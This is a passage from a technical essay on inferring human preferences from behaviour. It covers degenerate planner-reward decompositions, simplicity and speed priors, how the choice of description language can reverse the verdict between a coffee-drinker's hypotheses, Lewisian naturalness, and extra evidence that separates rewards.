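Each independent yes-or-no judgement of this kind adds about one bit, so 200 of them would produce the last row of the table. But disagreement among judges also means there are many sensible decompositions. If all $2^{200}$ combinations of answers were acceptable, and each took 1,200 bits, their combined weight would be $2^{200} \times 2^{-1200} = 2^{-1000}$, the same as that of a single 1,000-bit decomposition. For an observer who would accept any of them, the contingent judgements would then not reduce the total prior weight. The argument is strongest when the observer needs one particular set of answers, or when most combinations are unacceptable.

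Armstrong and Mindermann also appeal to history. Philosophers have thought about human rationality for thousands of years, and economists have tried to infer preferences from choices, but nobody has found a simple and explicit way to get from behaviour to a decomposition that people accept. This is rather weak evidence about description length, because a short recipe can be impossible to carry out. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes one that finds a shortest program for an object, given the object and the length of that program. It runs all programs of that length side by side until one of them outputs the object. The instructions fit in a few lines, but if the shortest program for a policy is 1,000 bits long, there are up to $2^{1000}$ programs to run. If the shortest program for human behaviour did contain a sensible planner and reward, "run this search and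 read off the two parts" would be a short description of them, even though no philosopher could have carried out the search.

A further argument compares regret, the difference between the value a person could achieve and the value they do achieve. Regret is zero everywhere for $(p_\pi, 0)$ and $(p_g, R_\pi)$, and the same at every step for $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. A sensible decomposition implies an elaborate map of where people go wrong and by how much, so its program must encode both the policy and that map. The reviewer who asked about the constants also objected that the submitted version assumed this extra complexity, but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing. The map would certainly be elaborate, but that leaves open the original question of whether it takes many bits to derive from the shortest program for the policy.

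### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

The critics' alternative to Conjecture 9, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the sensible decomposition is the simplest way to generate the policy, as in the first row of the table.

This is consistent with Proposition 7, even though $(p_\pi, 0)$ looks much simpler than any theory of human wants. A program for $(p_\pi, 0)$ has to specify what the person does in every situation, and the shortest specification might be "whatever someone with these wants and these biases would do". In that case the degenerate decomposition contains the sensible one, plus a wrapper of up to 20 bits that discards the wants. A search that tried shorter programs first would then find the sensible decomposition before any of the degenerate ones.

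The critics also object that a parallel argument would imply that simplicity is a bad guide to the laws of physics, which few people would accept. Let $C$ be the initial conditions of the universe, $L$ its laws, and $E = L(C)$ everything that ever happens. One degenerate account of $E$ has empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event. Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. The reasoning of Proposition 7 implies that both are at most slightly longer than the shortest account. One can also argue, as for Conjecture 9, that the true laws and conditions are complicated, that they contain information that the history does not, and that physicists have looked for them for centuries without finishing.

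The parallel with physics shows that near-minimal degenerate accounts are no threat by themselves, since physics has them too. It gives less reason to believe the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The same physical laws apply to a new state of the world at every moment, so history contains a huge number of examples of what they do with different inputs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a person's planner takes a whole reward function as its input, and we only ever see what it does with one. A compact rule that covers many examples saves many bits, but separating a planner from the only reward it has ever received offers no comparable saving.

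The shortest program for human behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward. It might have dozens of interacting parts, and people would then have to argue about which parts represent what the person wants and which an assistant should try to improve on. At least one of the critics accepts their logic but doubts their hypothesis for this reason.

A simplicity prior sometimes agrees with ordinary judgements about motives. Suppose a man says that he wants to help the poor, but gives little, gives to ineffective charities and gives only when others are watching. One explanation is that he cares about the poor, but this needs a separate excuse for each of these facts. Another is that he wants people to think he cares. Most of us would prefer the second, seemingly in large part because it is simpler. But one such case is not evidence about a whole person, and we may consider only these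 two explanations because of what we already assume people tend to want.

### Information and length

Part of the dispute is whether "contains more information than the policy" implies "is longer than the policy". Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument relies on this inference, which the critics reject.

A very short program can compute the first million digits of $\sqrt{2}$. Someone who reads the program learns how to produce the digits, which the digits alone do not reveal, so in one sense the program contains more than they do. But the length $K$ of an object is defined as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Here that is the same program, so its length equals the $K$ of the digits.

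In the same way, a decomposition always specifies something that the policy leaves open, such as whether a habit is a mistake. This may add no bits if the shortest program for the policy already contains the decomposition, which is why the formula above conditions on $\pi^*$. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that the shortest program for an object provides more information than the object does. We therefore have to show that a sensible decomposition is hard to derive from the shortest program for the behaviour, not only from a record of it. The evidence about cultures and survey questions doesn't show this.

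The critics are right that the argument for the conjecture has a logical gap. Its defenders can fairly reply that nobody has found a simple way to derive a map of human biases from behaviour, and that the burden of proof is on those who think one exists. That reply bears on whether the conjecture is plausible, but it does not close the gap.

### Predictions and counterfactuals

Another difference between physics and inferring wants weakens the parallel. A forecaster needs only $E$, so any pair of laws and conditions that generates $E$ is good enough. Physics' success at prediction is therefore weak evidence that simplicity finds the right division between laws and conditions.

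A wrong division between laws and initial conditions can give wrong answers about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the laws are a list of every event, and we ask what would have happened if an asteroid had started on a different course and missed the Earth. If we change the initial conditions and apply the laws, the dinosaurs still die out at the same time, because the list includes their extinction and does not depend on the initial conditions.

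An assistant that pursues a person's inferred reward always keeps the person's reward function and replaces their planner with its own to try to do better. All three degenerate decompositions predict the person perfectly but give hopeless answers once the planner changes.

The Danish car tax is a realistic case. According to Rawat and Rust, the economists' model implied that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions. If the economists had explained the high-tax years with a planner that ignores reward, they would have predicted no response to a new tax. With a zero reward function, they would also have found that no tax could make anyone better or worse off.

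If a simplicity prior picked the wrong decomposition, the consequences would be serious, and we could not detect the mistake from the predictions, which would still be good. None of this shows that the prior does pick the wrong one.

### Ruling out the degenerate cases

The three degenerate decompositions are easy to recognise, so one could exclude them. This takes very little information, because two bits, or two yes-or-no answers, are enough to pick the sensible decomposition from a list containing it and the three degenerate ones.

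A ban would have to cover many more than three decompositions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how to make near-copies of the original three by splitting all situations into two groups with some simple rule, then using $(p_\pi, 0)$ in one group and $(p_g, R_\pi)$ in the other. For example, our weekday coffee drinker might act from pure habit from Monday to Friday and, at weekends, want exactly what they do. This decomposition puts the policy neither wholly in the planner nor wholly in the reward, so a ban on the original three does not cover it. If the splitting rule adds 15 bits to 1,020, the near-copy takes 1,035 bits, and the simplicity prior still favours it over a sensible decomposition of 1,200 bits by a factor of $2^{165}$.

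More principled restrictions have similar problems. A limit on the complexity of the reward alone would allow $(p_\pi, 0)$, whose reward is as simple as possible, and a limit on the planner alone would allow the two greedy decompositions. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one can choose how to split the policy between them to meet that requirement. An observer who kept adding exclusions might end up specifying the sensible decomposition by hand.

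Whether near-copies are a problem again depends on the conjecture. If the sensible decomposition takes 1,000 bits, the prior favours it over the 1,035-bit near-copy by a factor of $2^{35}$, and the observer doesn't need to exclude anything. If it takes 1,200 bits, no short list of exclusions is likely to help.

### Speed priors

A simplicity prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so it might favour a very short program that simulates an entire universe with simple laws until somebody in it records this person's behaviour, and then copies the record. No human brain works like that, so it seems sensible to penalise slow programs as well as long ones.

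A speed prior does this. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the original version in 2002 and propose a variant that gives each program $q$ the weight

$$\frac{2^{-|q|}}{t(q)} = 2^{-(|q| + \log_2 t(q))}$$

where $|q|$ is its length in bits and $t(q)$ the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit, so a program that runs for a trillion steps pays about 40 bits for them. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on this prior does well. On a sequence that some program can compute deterministically in a reasonable (polynomial) time, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. As with the convergence theorems, the guarantee covers predictions only.

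In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate decompositions remain simple after this change. The planner $p_\pi$ does not use the reward, so running $(p_\pi, 0)$ takes about as long as running the policy. Every decomposition must produce the policy, so none can be both much shorter and much faster than the best program for $\pi$, and $(p_\pi, 0)$ is close to that limit.

The greedy decomposition looks more vulnerable. To find the action with reward 1, the planner $p_g$ has to check each action, and each check of $R_\pi$ runs the whole policy. With two drinks this doubles the running time, which adds one bit to the complexity, and with a thousand possible actions it adds about ten. The penalty would be much larger under a measure that adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the penalty by letting the planner read the reward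 function's source code. The planner can then detect that the code is $\pi$ in a wrapper, run $\pi$ once and output the result. On every other reward function it behaves like the ordinary greedy planner.

So a speed prior does not remove the degenerate decompositions, but it could change which account of the behaviour counts as simplest. It would at least penalise the account that simulates the universe. The critics' hypothesis can be adapted to speed priors: the sensible decomposition is the simplest way to generate the policy once running time counts towards complexity. The appendix gives no more reason to reject this version than the main paper gives to reject the original.

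### Adding what people say

Besides acting, people say things like "I should be exercising instead of watching television", which sounds like direct evidence about which parts of their behaviour reflect wants and which reflect mistakes. This might be a source of evidence that physicists lack, since they have no such statements to help them separate the laws of nature from initial conditions.

But talking is behaviour, so the policy already includes it. A planner that follows $\pi$ whatever the reward will produce the remark about exercise at the right moment. Armstrong (2020) extends this point to psychology papers, encyclopedias and fiction in *Learning human preferences*. Armstrong argues that one of the simplest explanations of all this text is that the people who wrote it are perfectly rational and wrote it to achieve some effect, as a dishonest politician does with a speech. That explanation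 remains possible even if we add the behaviour of every human being. A reader who doesn't yet know what a preference is can predict what psychologists will write but can't use their writing as evidence about preferences.

Armstrong accepts that a few examples might be enough to get started. If told that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, the algorithm might generalise correctly and then be able to use the rest of the literature. In a more pessimistic scenario, wants and biases share too much machinery in the brain for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste. Either way, the examples are normative assumptions that the observer has to supply from outside the behaviour. The number needed depends on the extra bits in the formula above. If a sensible decomposition needs 20 bits beyond the shortest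 program for the policy, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough in principle, but a handful of examples won't be enough if it needs thousands of bits.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a paper on learning how behaviour relates to rewards from labelled cases, cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the view that simplicity biases are insufficient to recover true preferences in general. That is fair if it means that simplicity biases are not guaranteed to be sufficient. The stronger claim, that a simplicity prior would lead an observer to a degenerate decomposition of human behaviour, still rests on Conjecture 9. Direct calculation is unlikely to settle it, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary object. An observer might write a 1,020-bit program for a degenerate decomposition and a 1,200-bit program for a sensible one, but there may be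 a shorter program for the sensible one that nobody has found.

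## Check whether the description language decides the result

Even if C (wants coffee) has a shorter description than T (wants tea and errs) in one programming language, T might have the shorter description in another.

The invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. Let $K_U(h)$ be the length of the shortest program for hypothesis $h$ in language $U$. Suppose $U$ and $V$ are both universal, meaning that each can run any program once it has a suitable interpreter. If an interpreter for $U$ takes $a$ bits in $V$, and an interpreter for $V$ takes $b$ bits in $U$, then for every $h$

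$$K_V(h) \le K_U(h) + a \qquad\text{and}\qquad K_U(h) \le K_V(h) + b$$

To run a $U$ program in $V$, we put the interpreter in front of it. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are constants because they don't depend on $h$, but the interpreters can be arbitrarily long, depending on the pair of languages.

The two inequalities imply that a switch from $U$ to $V$ can lengthen C by at most $a$ bits and shorten T by at most $b$. So if C is shorter than T by more than $a+b$ bits in $U$, it is also shorter in $V$. Few differences are that large, because interpreters for practical programming languages are thousands of bits long. If the difference is $a+b$ bits or less, C may still be shorter in $V$, but we would have to measure both hypotheses in both languages to find out.

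### Why the language rarely matters for prediction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior for predicting sequences in 1964. It gives a record $x$ the probability that a universal machine produces output starting with $x$ when its input is a series of coin flips:

$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over the minimal programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, so a record is more probable if short programs produce it, or if many programs do.

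Every program for $V$ has a counterpart for $U$ that is $b$ bits longer, so $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-b}M_V(x)$. Similarly, $M_V(x) \ge 2^{-a}M_U(x)$. The ratio $M_U(x)/M_V(x)$ therefore stays between $2^{-b}$ and $2^{a}$ however long the record $x$ becomes. As Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, each prior is then absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and their forecasts merge with probability 1.

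An awkward description language also adds only a limited amount of total prediction error. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the inequality $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\rho)}\rho(x)$ for any process $\rho$ in a very broad class that includes all computable ones. If $\rho$ is the true process, the total log loss of an observer who predicts with $M$ exceeds that of someone who knows $\rho$ by at most $K(\rho)$ bits, however long the sequence. A language that makes the shortest description of $\rho$ ten bits longer raises that limit by ten bits. For sequences without randomness, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the machine changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

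This is why people usually consider the choice of language harmless. The constant stays the same while the evidence keeps growing.

### Limits of the convergence defence

The defence covers a very wide range of priors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare Solomonoff's construction with the universal mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of all the processes in the broad class above. Each weight must be positive, the weights must add up to at most 1, and a program must be able to approximate them from below. They prove that the two constructions produce exactly the same priors, apart from the probability of the empty record. So for any weights that meet these conditions, some universal machine produces the resulting prior, and the instruction to "use a universal machine" hardly restricts the prior.

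Convergence requires even less. For each process in the class, the prior only has to assign at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the process assigns. Wood and colleagues construct a prior that meets this condition but does not come from any universal machine. Since all these priors converge, convergence gives no reason to choose one over another.

The processes in a universal mixture are probability distributions over records, and C and T have the same distribution. A mixture therefore needs only one weight for both. The convergence results describe how quickly that combined weight overtakes the weights of other processes, but not how to divide it between C and T.

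Neth adds limits that apply even to prediction. The forecasts of two universal priors merge on almost all sequences, but not on every one. Even when they eventually merge, they can disagree in the short run. For example, after ten zeros, a prior based on an ordinary language predicts another zero, while one based on a sufficiently strange language predicts a one.

Third, no algorithm can compute a universal prior. People have to use computable approximations, and these need not converge. Neth's argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior over breakfasts, we can build a sequence of drinks that the prior never learns to predict. The first drink is coffee. On each later morning, the drink is tea if the prior gives tea a probability below one half, and coffee otherwise. A program can generate this sequence, yet the prior never gives the next drink a probability above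 one half. If the prior gave the whole sequence a positive probability, its forecasts would eventually rise above one half, so it must give the sequence a probability of zero.

Different approximations can rule out different sequences, and then absolute continuity fails. Suppose one observer treats whether a person drinks coffee each morning as a fair coin toss, while another thinks there is a 1% chance that the person will drink coffee every morning forever and otherwise agrees with the first. After twenty coffees in a row, the second observer is 99.99% sure of coffee tomorrow and the first still says 50%. We could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but Neth points out that this would build in assumptions about the world, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

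These are problems for forecasters. An observer who wants to choose between C and T has a more basic problem, which would remain even if everyone could compute a universal prior exactly.

### Two languages and one record of breakfasts

C and T give every record the same probability, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds, as in the factorised posterior. Under a simplicity prior, this means

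$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{2^{-K(C)}}{2^{-K(T)}} = 2^{K(T)-K(C)}$$

The record $D$ does not appear on the right, but the language does, through $K$.

Suppose T takes 105 bits in both language $U$ and language $V$, while C takes 100 bits in $U$ and 110 in $V$. A simplicity prior then favours C by $2^5 = 32$ to 1 in $U$ and favours T by 32 to 1 in $V$. Let W (weakly wants coffee) take 80 bits in $U$ and 90 in $V$, so it starts 20 bits ahead of C in both. The table shows two observers who consider only these three hypotheses and watch the same person drink coffee on 80% of mornings.

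| | $U$, before | $U$, 152 mornings | $U$, 300 mornings | $V$, before | $V$, 152 mornings | $V$, 300 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: wants coffee | under 0.01% | 50.4% | 97.0% | under 0.01% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| T: wants tea and errs | under 0.01% | 1.6% | 3.0% | under 0.01% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| W: weakly wants coffee | over 99.99% | 48.0% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
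| Coffee tomorrow | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 79% | 80% |

W's 20-bit lead over C disappears after about 152 mornings. The 5-bit difference between C and T is smaller, but it never shrinks. Both observers end up forecasting coffee with 80% probability, but one is 97% sure that the person wants coffee and the other is 97% sure that the person wants tea.

The observers could reach these conclusions without noticing that their description language mattered. Each started with a universal prior, followed Bayes's rule, and now has a confident posterior and an excellent forecasting record. To discover the problem, they would have to repeat the calculation in the other language.

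### A language for any chosen answer

The languages $U$ and $V$ came with invented lengths, but it is easy to construct a language that favours a particular decomposition. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a recipe. Start with any universal language $U$ and define a new one as follows:

- The program "0" outputs T.
- A program that starts with "1" does whatever $U$ does with the rest of it.

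The new language is still universal, because it can run every $U$ program with one extra bit added. T now takes 1 bit and C takes 101, so the prior probability of T is $2^{100}$ times that of C. In Müller's example, the chosen object is a string of a million random bits, which has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on a natural machine and at least one half on the modified one.

Most readers would be suspicious of a one-bit code for a far-fetched hypothesis, but a less extreme version is harder to notice. If T's code is a particular 96-bit string starting with 0, instead of just "0", C takes 101 bits and the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of T. Every other hypothesis is one bit longer than before, so the odds between any two of them have not changed. Someone who checked the language on a thousand unrelated comparisons would therefore find nothing wrong with it.

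The proof by Wood and colleagues uses a more general tool, a coding theorem. Given a computable list of desired code lengths, the theorem produces a machine with those lengths, provided that the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over the list is at most 1. It applies equally to decompositions and processes. An observer could first decide how probable each account of the coffee drinker should be, and then obtain a language whose code lengths give those odds, up to rounding to whole bits.

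The information about T is now in the definition of the language instead of the program. An interpreter for $U$ takes one bit in the new language, but an interpreter for the new language takes about 105 bits in $U$, roughly the length of the full description of T. This difference suggests a way to recognise a rigged language, and Müller tried to turn this idea into a general solution.

### The variables that describe a situation

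A description language can affect the result even if nobody designed it to. An observer chooses which variables to record before writing any program, and that choice can determine which reward function has a short description.

In the version of the example where the coffee drinker wakes with a clear head after a day with coffee and with a headache after a day with tea, one possible reward is 1.39 for each coffee and nothing for a clear head. By the shaping formula, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1.54 for each morning with a clear head and nothing for the taste of coffee leads to the same behaviour, because drinking coffee today secures a clear head tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 today. With either reward, the same softmax planner chooses coffee on 80% of mornings, so only the descriptions of the reward functions can differ in length.

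| On waking | Drink | Compared with yesterday | Taste reward | Clear-head reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear head | coffee | same drink | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| clear head | tea | different drink | 0 | 1.54 |
| headache | coffee | different drink | 1.39 | 0 |
| headache | tea | same drink | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the first three columns determine the other, so an observer needs to record only two. Suppose one observer logs the drink and whether it is the same as yesterday's. In these terms, the taste reward is simply "1.39 if coffee", while the clear-head reward is the more complicated "1.54 if coffee and the same, or tea and different".

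A second observer records the same information about the same mornings, but logs how the person feels on waking and whether the drink is the same as yesterday's. In these terms, the clear-head reward is "1.54 if clear" and the taste reward is "1.39 if clear and the same, or headache and different". If the longer condition takes 16 more bits to describe, the first observer favours the taste reward by 65,536 to 1 and the second favours the clear-head reward by the same factor.

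As before, the choice between the rewards matters once the person takes the headache pill. They still choose coffee 80% of the time under the taste reward, but only 50% of the time under the clear-head reward.

A short rule translates one log into the other, so the constant in the invariance theorem is small here. The choice of language still reverses which reward is simpler, because the difference between their description lengths is also small. A third observer who logged both the drink and the state of the person's head would find the two rewards equally simple.

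Müller calls the general form of this problem renaming. To define the complexity of a box of gas, for example, a physicist first has to encode the positions and velocities of its particles as a string of bits, and could list either the positions or the velocities first. Any two such encodings differ by a computable rearrangement of the strings, and changing the encoding can change the complexity of a particular state. The observer must therefore choose how to encode the world as well as which universal machine to use.

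### Looking for a natural machine

If one language were clearly the right one, its result for C and T would carry more weight than the results from other languages. Müller proposed judging how natural each universal machine is by how easily other machines can imitate it. A natural machine can need a long program to imitate a rigged one, because the program must supply all the information hidden in the rigged machine's definition, while the rigged machine can imitate the natural one with a bit or two. Müller therefore considered a random walk over universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, which may turn it into an imitation of another machine. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning that it spent a fixed long-run share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights. Averaging over the machines with these weights would then give a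 simplicity prior that did not depend on any one of them.

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs a sequence of machines, each of which devotes almost all of its programs to imitating the next. The $i$-th machine passes control to its successor with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$, so the probability that the walk follows the sequence for ever is at least

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-2^{-i}) \approx 0.289$$

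A random walk with a 29% chance of never returning to its starting point cannot settle into a stationary distribution. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because most of each machine's computation goes into slightly modified copies of itself.

Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but the result then depends on which set is chosen. Suppose one such set favours C over T by 32 to 1. If we swap the strings that stand for C and T in the output of every machine in the set, Müller's results imply that the new set also has a stationary distribution, which favours T by 32 to 1. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either set, because it treats C and T as strings, regardless of what they mean. Müller concludes that every similar attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. This is proved for Müller's own construction, but for the others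 there is only an argument, though a good one.

Leike and Hutter consider a more modest requirement, that the chosen machine and some reference machine should each be able to imitate the other with a short program. This would exclude Müller's million-bit example. But they point out that choosing the reference machine raises the same problem. Some very bad machines would also meet the requirement.

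Their examples concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives a large weight to a trap. The trap is an environment that gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from the policy. Until then it behaves exactly like the ordinary environment, so its weight never falls while the agent follows the policy. In one version this weight stays at about 91%, and the agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 10% of the maximum reward. If the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can make it predict correctly only a third of the time, when guessing at random would be right half the time.

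The machine behind this prior can imitate the reference machine with only 4 extra bits. For the reference machine to imitate that machine, a program has to describe the policy, the 10% threshold and the reference machine itself, and this program can be short when the policy is as simple as doing nothing. A limit on the length of such imitation programs would therefore have to be very strict to exclude the trap.

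The agent and the breakfast observer each have two hypotheses that fit everything they see. The agent could find out whether the trap is real by disobeying once, but the observer could not tell which hypothesis is true by watching more breakfasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can reduce problems like the agent's, for example by having the agent act on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior.

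### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis looked for the privileged language in the world itself. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he asks what makes it true that a person has some beliefs and desires and not others. In a simplified model, an interpretation of a person consists of two functions, one that assigns probabilities to possible worlds and one that measures how much the person values each world. An interpretation fits if, according to these functions, the person's behaviour is always at least as good as any alternative.

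Lewis shows that very different interpretations can fit equally well. Two worlds are equivalent if the person receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Swapping the probabilities and values assigned to two equivalent worlds does not affect the fit. For example, people whom the coffee drinker will never meet might live well in one world and suffer in another, while everything the coffee drinker sees and does is the same in both. If the coffee drinker wishes these strangers well on one interpretation, the swap produces another on which the coffee drinker wants them to suffer. Unlike T, this interpretation does not imply that anyone is irrational. Assuming a perfectly rational planner therefore does not remove the ambiguity when beliefs are also unknown.

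Lewis's remedy is to add another constraint, charity, which favours interpretations that give people attitudes reasonable for someone who has lived their life. Part of being reasonable is having attitudes about natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. For example, an interpreter applying charity would take people to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

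Williams (2011) explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* that Lewis measures how natural a property is by the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, and that fundamental physics is the best guide to which properties those are. This is close to a simplicity prior with a fixed language. Lewis had the same reason as Müller to restrict the language. If we allow a predicate F that means "is such that this theory is true", any theory, however complicated, can be shortened to "something is F".

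For the coffee drinker, the proposal has two weaknesses. First, in practice, "coffee", "headache" and "mistake" would all have enormously long definitions in the vocabulary of physics, and nobody can say whether C or T would come out shorter. Williams adds that it isn't obvious how to measure the length of a definition, and suggests counting its logical connectives as a toy version. Second, wanting tea seems just as natural as wanting coffee, so naturalness does little to separate C from T, though it can exclude the desire about Mondays. The part of charity that could separate them is the presumption that people mostly do what they want, which is an assumption about people rather than about which properties are natural.

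Philosophers also disagree about the proposal in general. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák, 2021) discusses Williams's argument that naturalness cannot rule out a bizarre interpretation on which our words are about arithmetic. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that the orthodox account of what Lewis intended is wrong.

Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, argues that a main purpose of inquiry is to discover which concepts match the real divisions in nature. If the right prior had to use those concepts already, we would have to finish much of the inquiry before starting it. Some restriction on the language is still necessary, because otherwise we could choose one in which only fairies have short descriptions. Pruss suggests a language that suits human beings as communicators, and accepts that this choice is centred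 on humans. The justification is that human nature may require some trust in itself, and that a good God who loves the truth would make this trust well founded. Readers who don't share the premise about God have a weaker reason to expect the language to lead to the truth.

### A language built on human understanding of people

A human-centred language looks more promising for interpreting people than for physics. Armstrong's post *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* suggests that a person's mental concepts already work as a description language. People can quickly recall the distinctions they often need. A cook distinguishes a boning knife from a filleting knife, while most other people think of both as kitchen knives. Familiar situations therefore have short descriptions, while unfamiliar ones need rare concepts and extra qualifications, and the lengths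 of these descriptions behave like a prior.

Many of these concepts concern other people. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain behaviour by what someone wants, believes or forgets. A description language could have short commands for "wants", "has a habit of" and "slipped up", but none for "systematically does the opposite of what they want". C might take 40 bits in this language and T 70, because a description of T would have to set out how its planner works. The prior would then favour C by about a billion to 1, and most people would be happy with that result.

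The same approach could make the sensible decomposition of a person's whole behaviour the shortest one. The degenerate decompositions would then be longer, as they are under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, but by at most the constant $c$.

The language gives this result because its designers built their assumptions about people into its commands. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human observers must also rely on such assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, although they face the same ambiguity, so they must share some priors beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. A theory-of-mind language is one way to write down such normative assumptions. Using one is legitimate, but crediting the result to Occam's razor would be misleading, because the 30-bit lead of C over T measures how strongly the designers assumed that people pursue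 what they want.

The result also depends on whose understanding of people the language contains. If Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, languages based on their concepts could favour different decompositions, and the difference would be as permanent as the one between $U$ and $V$. Armstrong adds that evolution probably gave us social concepts because they help us deal with other humans, so they are not reliable outside social life. For example, they make Thor seem a simpler explanation of thunder than Maxwell's equations. A theory-of-mind language is therefore likely to work best on people much like its designers and to be less reliable for agents whose minds work differently.

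### What can still change the odds

The odds between C and T are permanent only if the hypotheses stay fixed. Odds between broader hypotheses, such as "wants coffee" and "wants tea", can still change a lot. The observer who used $V$ went from more than 99.99% sure that the person wants coffee to 3% sure, because most of the initial confidence, like Paul's, came from W.

The lengths must also stay fixed, but in practice an observer has to use the shortest programs found so far. If someone using $U$ found a 98-bit program for T to replace the 105-bit one, the odds would change from 32 to 1 for C to 4 to 1 for T. An observer might also switch to a better language. In both cases the odds change because the observer has revised the prior, not because of any breakfast observed.

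Finally, the result holds only if the observer has no evidence beyond the behaviour that C and T both model. Another kind of observation that is more probable under one than the other would change their odds, and both languages could then favour the same one. For example, an observation 1,024 times as probable under C as under T provides ten bits of evidence for C. It would raise the odds in $U$ from 32 to 1 for C to 32,768 to 1, and change the odds in $V$ from 32 to 1 for T to 32 to 1 for C.

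## Add evidence or assumptions that separate the remaining objectives

An observer cannot separate C (wants coffee) from T (wants tea and errs) by watching more breakfasts of the usual kind. To separate them, the observer can change the situation, record something other than the choice, or assume something about the person. Most published methods deal with shaping, and few address the tie between C and T.

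### Changing the environment

In the headache example, the record fitted both someone who prefers coffee (reward $r$) and someone who prefers tea but drinks coffee to avoid a headache (reward $r_h$). Suppose the observer now sees the same person with and without the pill that prevents the headaches.

With the pill, both drinks lead to the same state the next day, so the log odds of choosing coffee equal the difference in immediate reward. Without the pill, the log odds equal that difference plus 0.9 times the gap in long-run value between a clear head and a headache. If the person chooses coffee on 80% of clear-headed mornings without the pill and 20% with it, the difference in immediate reward is −1.386 and the gap in long-run value is (1.386 + 1.386)/0.9 = 3.08. Behaviour and long-run values together determine the reward, so the observer now has the whole reward table, up to a constant.

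Cao and colleagues prove the general result for agents that make softmax choices with a known noise level. If the reward is the same in two environments, the agent's policies in the two environments determine it up to an added constant, provided the transition probabilities differ enough that no non-constant shaping function in one environment changes the reward in the same way as a non-constant one in the other. If no reward fits both policies, the observer learns that an assumption was wrong.

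Environments that differ only slightly meet the condition in theory but give poor estimates, as Cao and colleagues note about the underlying linear equations. Suppose the pill works on only 5% of mornings. Someone with the reward $r_h$ would then drink coffee on 77.7% of mornings instead of 80%. Collecting ten bits of evidence against $r$ would take nearly twelve years, compared with eight or nine mornings if the pill always worked.

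Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design the environments in which an agent acts. The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state it reaches. Two such rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment exactly when they differ only by an added constant and a positive scaling factor. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They call the rest of the ambiguity experimental, and prove that a logarithmic number of well-chosen environments removes it unless the true reward is constant, which no experiment can rule out.

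A binary search illustrates why so few environments are enough. If a person's worst drink has value 0 and their best has value 1, the observer can offer them a choice between tea for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. Someone who takes the tea values it above 0.5, so the next offer can raise the chance of the best drink to 0.75. Ten such choices determine tea's value to within about 0.001. Amin and Singh show that when the observer can choose only from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

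### Different planning horizons

A change in patience can separate the rewards $r$ and $r_h$, just as a change of environment can. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, someone with the reward $r_h$ would give tomorrow's headache less weight and drink coffee on 54% of mornings, while someone with the reward $r$ would still drink it on 80%.

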